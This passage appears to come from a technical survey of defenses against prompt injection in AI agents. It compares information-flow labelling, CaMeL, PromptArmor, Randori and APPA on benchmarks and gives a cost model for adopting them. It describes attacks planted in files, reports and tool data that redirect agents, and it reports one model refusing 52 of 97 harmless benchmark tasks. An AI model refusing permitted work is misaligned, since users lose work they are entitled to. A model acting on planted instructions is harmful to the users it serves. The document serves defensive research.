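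A short calculation shows how quickly it happens. Suppose an agent makes n tool calls in a row and s of them, at random positions, bring in secret data. Every call from the first of these onwards is marked as secret, so the average share of marked calls is

s(n + 1) / ((s + 1)n).

With 20 calls, one secret input marks 52.5% of them on average, and four mark 84%. A marked call may still be allowed. Reading another internal file would normally be allowed, but emailing a customer might not be.

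Dividing the work among several agents can help, because each agent then has its own label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without a language model in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They generated more than 9,000 abstract tasks, each a set of tool calls in which some calls need the results of others, and spread the calls across networks of agents. An agent that received or passed on sensitive data stayed marked for the rest of the task.

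The researchers compared nine networks: a mesh, in which every agent has a direct link to every other, a star, in which all messages go through a coordinator, a ring, a hierarchy and five random networks. Denser networks, which have more of the possible direct links, had a smaller share of marked calls. The rank correlation between density and this share was −0.96, where −1 would mean the two orderings were exactly reversed. In a sparse network, messages pass through other agents on the way and mark them too.

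The effect was modest, which a rank correlation can't show because it measures how consistent a pattern is, not its size. With four sensitive calls out of 20, the star marked about five percentage points more calls than an ideal network with a direct link wherever the task needed one. The hierarchy marked about four points more and the ring about three. Even the ideal network must mark at least 20% of the calls, since four of them are sensitive.

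Using more agents also reduced the share of marked calls, but increased the number of links to monitor. A mesh of five agents has 10 links, and a mesh of 20 has 190. Giving all the sensitive tools to the same few agents reduced the share in every type of network.

These results suggest ways to arrange agents, but they don't predict how many real tasks would fail. Gregory and colleagues use "utility loss" to mean the share of marked calls, whether or not a policy would block them. Their simulated agents couldn't look for another way to do the task, and nobody could approve the release of any data. The correlation is also based on only nine networks. The researchers plan to test real agents next.

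### Later tests of CaMeL

Chang and colleagues took 40 of AgentDojo's office tasks with planted attacks, none of which worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, even without a defense. They then had a language model rewrite the cases so that each attack concerned the user's own topic, took effect only under some condition and changed only content. Without a defense, 17.5% of the rewritten attacks succeeded.

The table compares CaMeL with PromptArmor, a research defense that uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions. (The security company mentioned earlier has the same name.) "Tasks" means the share of user tasks completed under attack.

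| Model | Attacks, no defense | Attacks, CaMeL | Attacks, PromptArmor | Tasks, CaMeL | Tasks, PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 27.5% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 2.5% | 5% | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 5% | 12.5% | 32.5% | 75% |

On Luna, one attack succeeded against the property-based defense and three succeeded against PromptArmor. Across all three models, the totals were 4 and 10 out of 120, a difference that could still be chance. The difference in utility is much clearer, with 34 tasks completed under the property-based defense and 80 under PromptArmor. But not every learned filter preserves utility this well. A smaller detector let through as many attacks on Luna as PromptArmor did, and the agent completed only 40% of its tasks.

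The test also favors PromptArmor in two ways. Nobody adapted the attacks to it, and all the new attacks were designed to change content rather than add an action. A fixed plan helps least against content changes.

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies on and off. Some of the attack runs with CaMeL did not finish, so their totals differ.

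| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

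Turning on the policies stopped the few attacks that had worked, but it also nearly halved the number of completed tasks. Planning in advance had already stopped most attacks, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of a task and an attack, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for that task. On these tests alone, the policies don't seem worth the lost tasks. The reason to use them is that they also cover attacks nobody has tried yet.

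Other systems fail to complete tasks in the same way. TypeGuard, which checks agent-written programs before they run, completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a policy based on the sources of data reduced attack success on AgentDojo to below 1%, but agents under this policy completed fewer tasks than agents whose only defense was a repeated reminder of the user's request.

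### Why the results differ from the original ones

In its developers' tests, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later figures are much lower, and several differences help explain the gap.

The original figure covers all four of AgentDojo's environments, while Garby and colleagues tested only banking, which has several of the file-based tasks that the policies block. Li and colleagues criticize AgentDojo as a whole for containing few helpful instructions from third parties. For example, a real checkout page may tell a customer to log in first, and an agent that ignores all outside instructions will get stuck. CaMeL's utility dropped severely on their own benchmark, where every task includes at least one such instruction.

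CaMeL's planning model has to know the format of each tool's output in advance. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't specify it, so the developers added it for the original tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to do the same to get reasonable utility. They consider this a modest, one-time job, but a retest that skips it will partly measure the effect of missing documentation.

Peters-Gill and colleagues turned the policies off, whereas Garby and colleagues took measurements with them on and off. The quality of the policies also matters. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) notes that CaMeL and Progent use policies written by people who had the benchmark's full specification. A company, however, has to write policies for tasks it hasn't seen yet.

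A test may count a blocked call as a failure even though a real product would ask the user to approve it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) therefore reports utility twice, once with every such call denied and once with simulated human approval.

The figures from Chang and colleagues are for agents under attack, while the original 77% is not. A model's own behavior can also lower the score. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

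The size of CaMeL's drawbacks therefore depends on where it is used. A company considering it would learn more from a trial on its own tasks than from any of these percentages.

### Recovering some of the lost work

When a gate rejects a call, the agent can propose a different one. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) found that a system that did this was as secure as the gate alone and completed substantially more tasks.

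If a call needs more trust or a wider audience than the agent's label allows, though, somebody has to provide an exception. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that no sequence of reads will unblock such a call.

#### Letting the plan accept untrusted data

Randori's planning model can write an exception into its plan with a command called "endorse", which relabels a piece of untrusted data as trusted. The model writes the plan before it reads any untrusted data, so an attacker can't persuade it to add an exception. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing data can't make secret data public.

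Without this command, Randori completed 30 of 48 banking tasks with one model, down from 36, and 26 with another, down from 31. The command helps with tasks that require acting on a file's contents, and both successful attacks exploited it. Much of the recovered utility therefore came from accepting the risk the policy had ruled out.

Developers can limit that risk when the data has only a few possible values, as with the yes-or-no answers in FIDES. This doesn't work for account numbers, because nobody can list every legitimate one in advance. In that case the justification has to come from the user, who told the agent to pay whatever the file says.

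#### Alternative routes in APPA

APPA checks each call against the label the agent would have after making it. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step. The agent's label before the call would permit the email, but its label after reading the ledger would not. When a call fails, APPA looks for a permitted way to continue:

- complete a missing step, such as an earlier approval;
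- get permission for this exact call, from a person, a fixed rule or another model;
- run the data through an approved program that removes the sensitive parts;
- read the risky material in a temporary copy of the agent.

Suppose a support agent has to read a public bug report and then update an internal database. Reading the report directly would mark the agent as untrusted and block the update. Instead, the agent starts a copy of itself, which reads the report and may return only a ticket number, a severity level and the name of a component. APPA discards everything else the copy read or wrote. Text planted in the report can still make the copy rate a severe bug as minor, so the company has to decide whether to treat those three values as trusted.

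Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on 24 tasks from AgentThreatBench, a public benchmark, and on 20 office tasks of their own. Half the runs used a prompt that encouraged the agent to follow instructions it found in its data. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, and utility ranged from 64.2% to 91% depending on the benchmark, model and prompt. On the office tasks, APPA completed 88% to 90%, depending on the model. Control versions with permissive settings completed 90% to 92.5%, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks on them succeeded.

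The alternative routes account for most of that utility. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of the office tasks, compared with 56.5% without temporary copies and 35% without suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in either case, so the extra utility came with no measured loss of security.

These results are promising, but the researchers designed the office tasks and wrote the policies for them. The runs also repeat only 44 different tasks, so by the rule of thumb used earlier, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 7% on new tasks of the same kind. APPA completed fewer of the tasks involving poisoned memory than a FIDES configuration that left part of the memory unchecked. It also relies on somebody writing an accurate description of what each tool reads and does, and keeping it up to date.

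### Deciding whether the trade is worth it

A company can compare the two costs if it estimates a few quantities for some fixed amount of work:

- h, the number of harmful actions the agent would propose;
- D, the damage from each one that goes through;
- m₀ and m₁, the shares of them that go through under the current control and under the property with its fallback;
- f₀ and f₁, the numbers of harmless actions that each arrangement stops;
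- w, the cost of stopping a harmless action, such as a delay or an unfinished task.

The property is worth adopting if

h × D × (m₀ − m₁) > (f₁ − f₀) × w.

The left side is the damage the property prevents, and the right side is the extra work it disrupts. Dividing the right side by h × (m₀ − m₁) gives the break-even value of D, above which the prevented damage outweighs the disrupted work.

The table applies this to 100,000 actions. The current control is a classifier that misses 17% of harmful actions and stops 0.4% of harmless ones, as in Anthropic's test of auto mode. The property stops all harmful actions. It also stops 9.1% of harmless ones, as in the worked example, except in the fourth row. Each needless stop costs $5, an invented figure.

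| Situation | Fallback | Break-even damage per harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful actions | Refuse | About $250 |
| 1 harmful action, an accident | Refuse | About $256,000 |
| 1 harmful action, by an attacker who can always fool the classifier | Refuse | About $43,000 |
| The same attacker, but the property stops only 1% of harmless actions | Refuse | About $3,000 |
| 1 harmful action, an accident | Ask a user who catches 13.6% | None, because the classifier alone is safer |

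For a rare accident, the property makes sense only if the damage would be very large. Leaking a customer database might be damaging enough, but deleting a file that has a backup would not. If nobody can repair or compensate for the harm, a company may reasonably choose the property even when the estimate is slightly unfavorable, because h and D are uncertain.

If an attacker can try many variations, the average miss rate understates m₀, which may be close to 1. An attacker who can make only one attempt, without learning why it failed, is closer to the accident case.

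Reducing the false-alarm rate f₁ from 9.1% to 1% of harmless actions lowers the break-even damage to about a fourteenth of its previous value. Better records, a more precise property, or an alternative route like APPA's can each do this. A company can measure f₁ beforehand by running the check on ordinary work for a few weeks without blocking anything.

In the last row, the fallback is to ask the user, who approves 86.4% of harmful actions, so m₁ is larger than m₀ and no amount of damage justifies the switch. A company that can't refuse actions automatically should find out how often its users catch harmful ones before it replaces a classifier with a property.

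A defense can also affect how many tasks get done during an attack. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) quotes figures showing that Progent lowered utility from 79.4% to 76.3% without an attack but raised it from 54.0% to 61.3% during one. At those rates, Progent would increase the number of completed tasks only if attackers targeted more than about 30% of them. Few companies face that many attacks, so the case for such a defense usually has to rest on the damage it prevents.

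The calculation also covers only the named harm. If an attacker can get the same result in a way the property doesn't cover, the damage prevented may be close to zero. For example, a company that blocks payments to unlisted accounts should check whether planted text could add an account to the list. If it could, the company needs to protect the list too before counting any benefit from the rule.
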